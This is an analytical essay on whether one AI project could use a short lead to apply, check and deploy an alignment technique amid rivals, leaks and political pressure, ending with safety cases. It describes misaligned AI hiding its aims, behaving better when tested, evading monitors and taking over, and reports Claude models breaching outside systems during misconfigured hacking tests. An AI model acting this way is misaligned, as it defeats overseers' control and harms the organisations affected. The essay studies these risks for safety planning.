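# Whether one project could safely deploy a powerful aligned AI under competitive and political pressure

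## Why an aligned system does not settle what to do with it

The alignment problem is the technical problem of building an AI system that reliably acts as its developers intend, even when nobody is observing it and in situations its training did not cover. The deployment problem is the problem of deciding whether to build a very powerful AI system, when to use it and for what purpose. An organisation on the verge of building such a system has to make these decisions without being sure how safe the system is or how close its rivals are to building theirs. Even if the organisation knows how to make its own AI safe, competitors who lack that knowledge or do not care about it may soon have AI just as powerful.

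Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, explained the deployment problem for a general audience in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He compares AI developers to racers crossing a minefield. Each wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. A developer that rushes may cause a global catastrophe itself, but waiting may allow someone less careful to cause one.

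Karnofsky thinks staying out of the race does not solve this. He hopes that, at any given moment, cautious developers together have the power to "contain" incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containment may require powerful AI, and if everyone who worries about the danger gives up building it, the strongest systems will probably belong to incautious developers.

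Karnofsky also doubts that ordinary business incentives will lead developers to build robustly safe AI systems, since making a system safe enough to sell may take far less effort. When developers see a system misbehave, they train the behaviour out, but the training may instead teach the system to hide its aims until humans can no longer stop it. It is hard to know how someone will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen them without it, which Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. Even if a safe system took only about ten per cent more effort than a dangerous one, the situation would remain precarious, because many developers might skip the extra effort.

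### An example with two projects

Suppose two projects, Alder and Birch, can both build frontier AI. A project here can be a company, a state programme or a joint body. Alder has found a technique that makes its system aligned. Birch has no such technique, and it will be able to build a system as capable as Alder's in eight months, which gives Alder an eight-month lead.

Alder needs three extra months to apply the technique and check the result, and the technique makes the finished system somewhat slower. The extra time, money and computing power, together with any lost performance, make up the alignment tax. After those three months, Alder has five left in which nobody else has a system of this power. If the technique took nine months, Birch would be ready first, and Alder would have to choose between skipping the technique and giving up its lead.

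In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a similar case, in which a control method takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. In a tight race, a team that stops for those six months may lose the lead to a less careful team, and the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Lost performance has the same effect. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a project well ahead of the rest could use it without losing its lead.

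With five months in hand, Alder has to decide whether to deploy its system, either inside the project or outside it. It could deploy the system internally by setting many copies to work on its own AI research. It could also sell access to the public, lend the system to a government, or leave it switched off. Birch's system is still on the way whatever Alder chooses. The acute risk period is the time during which some project could cause a global catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system. Alder's technique removes only Alder from the projects that might do so, and the period lasts until neither Birch nor any later project can.

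Alder could also give the technique away. To use it, Birch would have to believe that its own system is dangerous, trust a competitor's method, and accept a three-month delay while other projects catch up. Even if Birch trusted the technique completely, it could still hurry, because an aligned system does what Alder intends and Birch may have good grounds to fear those intentions. Bostrom separates the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people empowered by such an AI use it for the common good.

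### Where the question comes from

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might come to dictate the future. To do so, it would need a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The level required changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

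A project reaches this position when its lead in capability over everyone else grows large enough. Leaders in a technology have often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next group. Bostrom argues, in Grace's summary, that AI could make even a short lead matter. If progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far inferior when the leader's system becomes superintelligent. The leader could then end the acute risk period alone. It could also impose its will on everyone else, which is why the prospect frightens people who have no objection to the leader's engineering.

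Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a guest contribution to the same page. Christiano argued that new technologies usually diffuse, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same reasoning, a project spending a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump, and the largest AI companies have moved much closer to that level of spending since 2014. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore less reassuring than it was, although the point about diffusion has held up well so far.

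The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, linked alignment and deployment more closely. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) worked backward from a good long-run future and asked what would most likely have to precede each step.

The argument starts from the premise that humanity does not yet know what a good long-run future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period to work this out. That period cannot begin while AI may cause a catastrophe within a few decades, so the acute risk period has to end first, which requires some technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought the most likely way to get this technology in time was to give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, a small set of concrete tasks in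 science and engineering. Writers on AI risk call a single large action of this kind a pivotal act. The system must be aligned and have no more capability than those tasks require. MIRI called such a system "minimal aligned AGI". To build one, a project needs a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how the system solves problems. That understanding depends on choosing, early on, designs that are easier to align.

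A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, corrected misreadings of this. "Minimal" refers to the system's capabilities, not to the effort spent on safety. Each added capability brings new ways to fail, so developers should over-engineer the system's safety and also keep its abilities narrow. The chain was a description of what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a plan for MIRI to build AGI.

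According to MIRI, an "operationally adequate" project would need strong operational security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, enough resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment. According to the follow-up, trustworthy command meant that everyone in the chain of command understands the danger and that non-technical managers cannot interfere when the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017, MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

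The whole argument is conditional, and MIRI attached no probabilities to its steps. It also allowed that other, less likely paths might lead to a good outcome. MIRI thought that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned after the fact without delays of several years, but today's leading developers are only months ahead of their followers. If MIRI was right about the delay, nobody now has the lead that its path requires. Karnofsky's picture is less demanding, since several cautious projects could share the work of containment and use each safe system to help build the next, and no single project would have to complete that work alone.

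### The assumptions that make it hard

Alder would be in a comfortable position if Birch were ten years behind, if the technique cost nothing, if Birch were bound to adopt it, or if Birch's mistakes could hurt only Birch. The difficulty depends on assuming that none of these is true, and people who study AI accept some of those assumptions more than others.

The least controversial claim is that several projects are close together. People disagree more about whether they will stay close once AI does much of the work of building better AI. A small lead could widen abruptly if Bostrom is right about acceleration, but probably won't if Christiano is right about diffusion.

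The size of the safety tax, meaning what a developer gives up to make its AI safe, is more open to dispute. Karnofsky has become fairly optimistic, and said in 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that a company that makes good choices can get very big benefits for a very small safety tax. He has an interest in this being true because he works at Anthropic and his wife is its co-founder and president. His examples include filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Such filters are useful, but they do not ensure that a system more capable than its overseers reliably does what they intend. Nobody can yet say how large a safety tax a technique for that would impose.

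A good alignment technique may also spread beyond its inventor, since methods are easy to copy. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay addressed to governments, urges states to publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests while keeping their capabilities private. It argues that they would lose a little lead time and gain a great deal of safety. Karnofsky likewise hopes that companies will copy safety measures once these are cheap enough.

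Publishing a method does not give other developers a reason to use it. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that too many developers do not believe in the risks, or do not mind them, and would be delighted if a careful competitor slowed down. The record on simpler safeguards supports him. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported on tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that encode the trained model. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking and biology tasks, yet it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the testers set. Refusing harmful requests is different from alignment, because a model that helps an attacker may be behaving as its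 developers intended. Still, the basic methods for training a model to refuse are public and well known. If even those methods do not spread along with capability, there is little reason to expect that a newer and more expensive technique would.

The most contested assumption is that one careless deployment can harm everyone. Karnofsky's own essay includes an argument against it. If safe AI systems are widely used and are finding and patching security holes, a misaligned system of similar power will have fewer holes to exploit and more trouble making money and gaining allies. In the 2025 interview, he adds that responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones, and that the side with ninety per cent of the resources has usually won.

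Bostrom is sceptical of this kind of safety in numbers. AIs built from the same template may share a flaw, and they may find ways to coordinate that humans lack. He observes that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Some technologies may also favour attack so strongly that a well-defended majority is no help. His example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to protect against.

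How much Alder's five months can help depends on which of them is right. If defence can keep up, a mistake by Birch would be serious but the world would recover, and Alder could use the time to strengthen everyone's defences. If attack has the advantage, those months would help little unless Alder, or someone with more authority, can keep Birch from deploying at all.

### The position in December 2026

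A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now build the most capable systems and keep their best models' weights private. Chinese and open-weight developers are some months behind. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to a Japanese summary by HeadTopics (2026) of an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. A real Alder would therefore have several Birches behind it, some of which let anyone download and modify their models.

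Unlike Alder, no real developer has, as of December 2026, an alignment technique that it can show to be sufficient for systems much more capable than the people overseeing them. In 2025, Karnofsky described the science of making AI safe as immature.

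## The time, secrecy and resources the project would need

A project with an alignment technique has to fit three jobs into its lead. It must apply the technique, check that the technique has worked, and then use the system for something that reduces the danger from everyone else. Leaks shorten the time available, because a rival that gets hold of the project's ideas or weights will catch up sooner. With every term in months, the project succeeds only if:

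lead − leakage ≥ time to apply + time to check + time to use

Suppose, for illustration, that Alder leads Birch by four months instead of eight. Leaks shorten that lead to three months. Applying the technique takes a month and a half and checking the result takes another month, so Alder has about two weeks left to use its system. That might be enough time to search important software for security holes, but it is hardly enough for anything that needs a factory, a treaty or a new law.

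That half-month is a small difference between larger numbers, and Alder does not know the largest of them, its lead, because that depends on what Birch has built in private. If the lead is equally likely to be anything between three and five months, Alder has a one-in-four chance of having no time to use its system and a one-in-four chance of having a month or more. It may not learn how long its lead was until Birch announces its own system.

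The table varies the technique and the security around it. All the figures are invented, and all are in months.

| Illustrative case | Lead | Lost to leaks | Apply | Check | Left for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheap technique, added to a finished model | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Technique that needs a new training run | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Theft of the weights on the day training ends | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

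If the technique takes one week instead of six, Alder has more than three times as long to use its system. Checking then becomes the largest delay, and a faster technique does little to shorten it, because Alder needs just as much evidence that the technique has worked.

If the technique works on a model that has already finished training, Alder can practise on older, weaker models and do part of the work before its lead begins. But if the technique has to be used from the start of training and Alder discovers it late, Alder must retrain the model, which the table shows would take more time than it has. MIRI fears a severe version of this case, with delays lasting several years.

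An aligned system may also run more slowly than an unaligned one for as long as it is in use. If it works at a fraction *s* of the unaligned system's speed, a job that would have taken *u* months takes *u*/*s* months. At half speed, it would do in Alder's half-month what an unaligned system does in a quarter of a month. At a hundredth of the speed, the handicap Bostrom imagined, it would do what an unaligned system does in less than four hours.

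### How long leads are in practice

The leading American AI companies usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a substantial concession, and a close race makes the concession look larger. But independent measurements also show a close race.

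The leading AI developer may have little or no lead over its closest rival. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

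The gap to open-weight models is larger and depends on how one measures it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. The 93-day figure for early December adds the 29 days since then. That running figure grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops, so a single reading can mislead. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

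Raschka's older figures show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. But the gap in hacking ability has narrowed by AISI's estimates. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months in the summer. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

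These figures only approximate the lead in the inequality, because they compare published models, and companies may reach the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. Benchmarks can also make the follower look closer than it is. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and probably six, partly because he expected it to do worse in practical work than on tests.

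The figures also show how long rivals take to match a model that they can use and study. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, clearly distilled Claude, meaning that it trained its model on Claude's outputs, but that this accounts for only part of the result. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also judged that distillation alone could not explain the results, as The Decoder reported in *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. If distillation helps even somewhat, a project that sells access to its best system gives away part of its lead. Using the system only internally may preserve more of that lead, but the project would forgo the revenue from selling access.

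A month's lead also represents more progress when development is faster. According to the same WPXI report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. At double the speed, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Mowshowitz similarly writes that "the months are denser now" in discussing the shrinking gap between Chinese and American models.

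Whether this helps Alder depends on how much AI can speed up the safety work. If AI systems can apply and check the technique, those two terms shrink as progress accelerates, and a short lead may be enough. If the work needs human judgement, or experiments that take a fixed time to run, Alder has the same few months to understand a much more powerful system. I expect checking to speed up least, because a project that relies on its AI to certify that same AI is assuming part of what it is trying to show.

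### What safety measures cost

The best public estimate of the computing power a safeguard needs comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power a model uses to produce the output being monitored, though this varies a good deal between kinds of work.

The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within thirty minutes. If staff cannot establish within another thirty minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

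With a fixed supply of chips, a 20 per cent overhead means that the system does about five-sixths of the work it otherwise could. Alder would get about twelve and a half days' work from its half-month, which I think is tolerable. The overhead might fall further. Some companies already run a small model alongside a large one to draft its text, and a commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?*, an online post about preparing for very capable AI soon, suggested training the small model to flag scheming as well. Once it was trained, the monitoring would use almost no extra compute. This is only a proposal, and it would replace the lightweight detectors more easily than the compute-heavy investigators.

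Lost time is harder to make up than computing overhead. A rich company can buy more chips, but each week of delay shortens its lead by a week. OpenAI wrote that stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a two-week pause in some of its training lasted as long as Alder was in use.

The measured overhead of monitoring is a poor guide to what Alder's technique would require. Monitoring can catch a system that misbehaves, but it does not make the system aligned, and it may miss a system that hides its intentions well. The measurements show only that a project could bear the overhead of one useful layer of protection.

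### Six conditions for an adequate project

An AI researcher asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, what a good project would look like. He answered in a document that he wrote in 2017 and MIRI published in 2022. In it, he divided MIRI's idea of an "operationally adequate" project into six dimensions, each with a scale from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent".

The first dimension is trustworthy command. At the adequate level, the whole board has the understanding of the danger that MIRI required, and would not object if the technical leaders had a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to everyone. Today's leading companies do better than the token level, since their chief executives discuss the danger openly and Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. No company is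 publicly known to have given its technical staff a way to erase the disks, and since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its leaders have also had to answer to shareholders.

Closure is the ability to keep research secret. In an adequate project, all staff understand and accept the need for secrecy, and they share information internally only with those who need it. Open-weight developers do not attempt closure. The leading American developers keep their weights private, but largely for commercial reasons, and they sell access to models that rivals can learn from. Employees can also take what they know to a competitor, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Yudkowsky's document.

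Yudkowsky considers a project's operational security adequate if a major government could not quietly steal its work without unusual effort. To meet this standard, the project must screen staff as if for a government security clearance and run the AI in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, never on a commercial cloud. A company cannot disconnect a model that it serves to millions of customers. It could in principle isolate a more powerful model for internal use, but it would earn nothing directly from that model.

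The fourth dimension, commitment to the common good, matters so much to Yudkowsky because of the power he thinks the first safe system would give its operators. The system would be weak compared with a true superintelligence and would need constant supervision. To stop anyone from building something more dangerous, its operators would have to watch every other project closely, and they could then veto any ambitious use of AI anywhere. An adequate project therefore commits itself to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, and in the meantime does not act on every idea it thinks is good. OpenAI's stated mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a public purpose, but Yudkowsky says that a mission statement is not enough.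 Many people would also object to his standard, since it leaves a small group to decide what humanity would want.

He considers alignment mindset the hardest dimension. An adequate project treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it. Its technical lead can invent new safety measures instead of patching old ones, and has enough authority to overrule everyone else. The project writes down the assumptions its safety depends on and keeps checking them. It also aims for a minimal system in MIRI's sense. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by demanding stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training than it used to. But the leading companies are doing nearly the opposite by competing to sell the most capable general models they can make.

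Outsiders can hardly apply this standard. Yudkowsky argues that people without the right mindset cannot recognise it in others, and he wrote that success would essentially have to depend on trusting either him or Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, with a possible exception for Paul Christiano. When the document appeared in 2022, a MIRI staff member said in the comments that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue. Their criticisms of other projects could still be right, but it is odd to rely on them to certify a project as adequate.

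The last dimension is resources, which for Yudkowsky means the money, talent, computing power and private insights that produce a lead. He counts a one-year lead over the field as improving and a two-year lead as adequate. The leading companies now have far more money than any AI project had in 2017, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering alone. But their rivals are rich too, so the money has not bought them such a lead. Of the dimensions that can be measured in months, this is the one on which today's leaders are furthest from adequate.

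Merging projects would not necessarily help. Yudkowsky argues that a combined project has the lower of its members' levels on dimensions such as closure and security. If a project that screens all its staff merges with one that does not, the combined project has unscreened staff. Alder could buy Birch and gain a longer lead over everyone else, then lose some of that lead through Birch's leaks.

He demanded secrecy and a long lead because he expected a project to spend at least a year with a system that it could not yet align well enough to prevent a catastrophe. During that time, anyone who had the system could cause a catastrophe by removing its safeguards and running it at full power. On that forecast, applying and checking the technique take at least twelve months, and no current company could satisfy the inequality. If Karnofsky is right that making a system safe can take little extra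 work, a project could manage with a much shorter lead, but it would still need leaders whom others could trust and protection against theft.

### Theft of weights and of ideas

A thief who copies the weights does not have to repeat the training that produced them. If Birch steals Alder's weights on the day training ends, Alder loses its lead, however many months Birch would otherwise have needed to catch up. Even a very large model can fit on a single portable drive. Kimi K3, one of the biggest open-weight models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Running it is harder, since one recommended configuration calls for 64 or more AI chips, which would stop most amateurs but not a state or a large company.

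The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attackers it should defeat. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 stops criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable states. Only level 5 is meant to withstand such a state's top-priority operations. Yudkowsky's adequate standard is close to level 4, because security that meets it could still fail against an unusual effort by a government.

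Level 4 might be ample for an ordinary company's secrets. But if a government believed that Alder was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, stealing Alder's weights would become one of its top priorities. Alder would need level 5 while it was trying to move fast. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project, found frontier AI research vulnerable to espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and to sabotage. It examines computer networks as well as staff, buildings, the supply of hardware and the stray signals that machines emit as they compute.

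Ideas are easier to steal than weights because an employee can carry them in their head, and Alder may never find out. A stolen idea usually shortens a rival's work without ending Alder's lead at once, but Yudkowsky feared the effect could be large. He guessed that a rival with a careful project's key ideas could build a dangerous, unalignable version with a tenth of the labour. He offered no evidence for that figure, but it is plausible that the rival would save labour by skipping the failed experiments and the safety work.

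Security takes time, so Alder cannot simply maximize it. Isolating its servers is worth doing if it delays the work by a week but prevents leaks that would shorten Alder's lead by a month. But if strict secrecy keeps its alignment researchers from talking to one another, it may delay applying the technique by more time than it saves. Secrecy may also keep out critics who would have found a mistake in the technique.

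### Whether to publish the technique

The alignment technique is the one secret Alder may want its rivals to learn. If Birch adopts it, Birch's system no longer poses the kind of threat that made Alder's lead so important. But a description of the technique may also teach Birch how to build a more capable system, and so allow Birch to have one sooner.

How serious this is depends on whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated. A procedure for correcting a finished model may reveal little about how Alder trained it, but Alder could hardly explain a technique that shapes all of training without explaining the training itself. Yudkowsky expected alignment to severely constrain the system's design, in which case publishing the technique would mean publishing much of the design. Some methods also improve both safety and usefulness. For instance, teaching a model not to cheat on its tasks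 may make it better at doing them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is more hopeful about publication. It describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies can adopt published safety methods and good practices attract the best staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and it doesn't establish that the companies adopted the practices. He also concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

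Suppose publishing the technique would shorten Alder's lead by another month. Alder would lose its half-month of use and any chance of acting alone. The loss is worthwhile if Birch and the projects behind it adopt the technique, because Alder would then no longer need to act alone, but not if they take only the parts that make their systems more capable. Some of them might do that, as the record of open-weight models on simpler safeguards suggests.

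Alder can ease the dilemma by publishing its tests and any procedure that works on finished models, as *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* urges governments to do, and sharing the rest only with developers who agree to protect it. Releasing a technique early, while systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, would also give rivals time to try it and find its flaws. If Alder waits until its own system is finished, Birch has to judge an unfamiliar method in the last weeks of a race.

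### How political will sets the lead

Governments and company leaders can lengthen or waste one company's lead over another. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, based *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) on this idea. Each plan suits a different level of willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, with real enforcement, that slows AI development. In Plan B there is no such agreement, but the US government treats a longer lead for American companies as a national priority and helps protect it. In Plan C the government gives no serious help, and the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan D the company is unwilling to do even that, and safety depends on a few concerned employees.

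The inequality looks different under each plan. A company following Plan C has whatever lead competition has left it, at present a few months at best. Under Plan D the length of the lead hardly matters, because the company uses the time for something else. An eight-month lead is no use to Alder's alignment researchers if its managers release the system as soon as it can make money. The essay *Ten people on the inside* imagines such a company, with about ten staff who care about misalignment and have a minimal budget. They can use only measures that burden the company very little. The essay says they could still reduce the risk substantially, and considers it very likely that at least some companies will be this careless if many deploy powerful AI at once.

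*The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A. The essay attributes most of this relative reduction of about 84 per cent to political will, which works partly by buying time to apply safety research. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and nobody can test them. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more careful companies and better-informed governments, so extra time would not explain the whole difference in risk.

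*AI 2027* presents a version of the short-lead case as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry on their research group, the AI Futures Project. In the story, a leading American company automates its AI research while a Chinese project, which has stolen the weights of one of the company's models, follows close behind. The company's staff then find signs that their newest system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings.

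In one of them, the company races on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company's leaders vote to slow down. They shut off the suspect system, go back to an older model they understand better, and build its successors so that humans can read their reasoning. The American government makes up for some of the lost time by giving the company the computing power of its domestic rivals. The company uses its lead to work on safety and gets an aligned system in time.

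This ending illustrates the inequality well, and shows how much has to go right. The evidence of misalignment arrives while there is still time to act on it, an older and safer model is available, and the new technique works within months. The scenario assumes each of these conditions, so it shows that a short lead could be enough, but not that it probably would be. The ending is also not entirely happy, because the company solves the control problem but a small group of people ends up in charge of the result. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

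*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, describes what the group would prefer. The American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). Several companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly and under a deal that each side could verify.

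A decade would be long enough for almost any plausible delay from applying and checking an alignment technique, including the multi-year delays that MIRI feared. In 2017, Yudkowsky classed a single global project with ten extra years for alignment as "unrealistic". The plan in *AI 2040* gets the time from a shared limit on everyone's speed rather than from one developer's lead, so it does not need a single project. However, the United States and China would have to keep to that limit for ten years, and any project that secretly broke it during that time could gain the advantage that the others had given up.

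## Showing that the system is safe enough

Alder has set aside a month to check that its technique worked. Alder needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Good test scores will not be enough, because they do not show why the system would be safe in a particular job. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers borrowed the idea from them.

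### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this system will not cause a serious breach of anyone's computers while it does this job for two weeks". The developer specifies the job, the period and the harm because a system may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. The developer then divides the claim into sub-claims narrow enough to test or inspect, gives the evidence for each, and states what doubt remains. This lets a critic point to the step that fails rather than only dispute the conclusion.

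In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might use into four types. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument accepts that it might be able to, but holds that restrictions and monitoring would stop it. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system would behave well even if nothing stopped it from doing harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of an AI adviser that has earned its developers' trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need the later types as their systems grew more capable.

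Companies first relied on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, told Transformer that companies implicitly treated low test scores as evidence of safety (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. They have failed for hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026).

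A narrower inability argument can still hold after the broad one fails. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tests whether models can get around oversight unnoticed and reason about their own situation. A model that lacks these skills probably could not carry out a hidden plan, even if it were a good hacker. The models of early 2025 did not have these skills to a worrying degree, but that result is little evidence about the models of late 2026.

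*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by researchers from AISI and Redwood Research, works through the example of a company that fears a model it uses internally might leak sensitive data. One team gets the model to attempt leaks while another runs the safeguards, and the company estimates the real risk from the results. The estimate is sound only if the first team draws out the model's full ability, the safeguards work as well in daily use as in the exercise, and the company leaves a margin for error.

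Alder wants to go further and show that its system is aligned. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such a case for a system trained through debate, a method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers before a judge. The case depends on four claims: the system has learned to debate well, debating well makes it mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and occasional errors are acceptable in its job. Each claim still needs research, so a project could not just fill in the outline during its last month.

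### A small case for Alder

Suppose Alder wants to use its half-month to search widely used software for security holes and draft repairs. The system will run on servers with no outside connection, and engineers will inspect every repair before sending it out. The claim, as above, is that the system will not cause a serious breach during that time.

| Sub-claim | Evidence Alder could offer | Remaining doubt |
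|---|---|---|
| The system cannot reach outside networks | Inspections, and attempts by hired hackers to find a way out | Someone may have misconfigured a server |
| Monitors would catch misbehaviour in time | The share of staged attempts that the monitors caught | Real attempts may be subtler |
| Engineers would notice a repair that hides a new hole | Trials with repairs that Alder has sabotaged | The system may know tricks that the engineers do not |
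| The system does not try to cause harm | Its behaviour in tests, and signs from its internal activity | It may behave better when it recognises a test |

Misconfiguration has already undermined real tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

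Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only after coming across them while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. A company that stopped after the first search would have reported three incidents in good faith and missed the fourth.

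### What the numbers allow

If Alder is 95 per cent sure of each sub-claim, the sub-claims are independent, and the case needs all four, then Alder can be only about 81 per cent sure of the whole:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

To be 95 per cent sure of a safety argument with four independent steps, the project would have to be about 98.7 per cent sure of each step. Dividing a claim into more steps makes it easier to inspect, but every extra step that the argument needs is another place where it can fail.

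In a good design, the layers back one another up. If a breach could happen only when all four sub-claims were false, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance of a breach would be 0.05 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 160,000. Real failures are seldom so independent. A system that is good at hiding its intentions could use that same skill to pass the alignment tests, avoid the monitors and fool the engineers. If there is a 1 per cent chance of something that defeats every layer at once, the risk of a breach is at least 1 in 100, however reliable each layer looks on its own.

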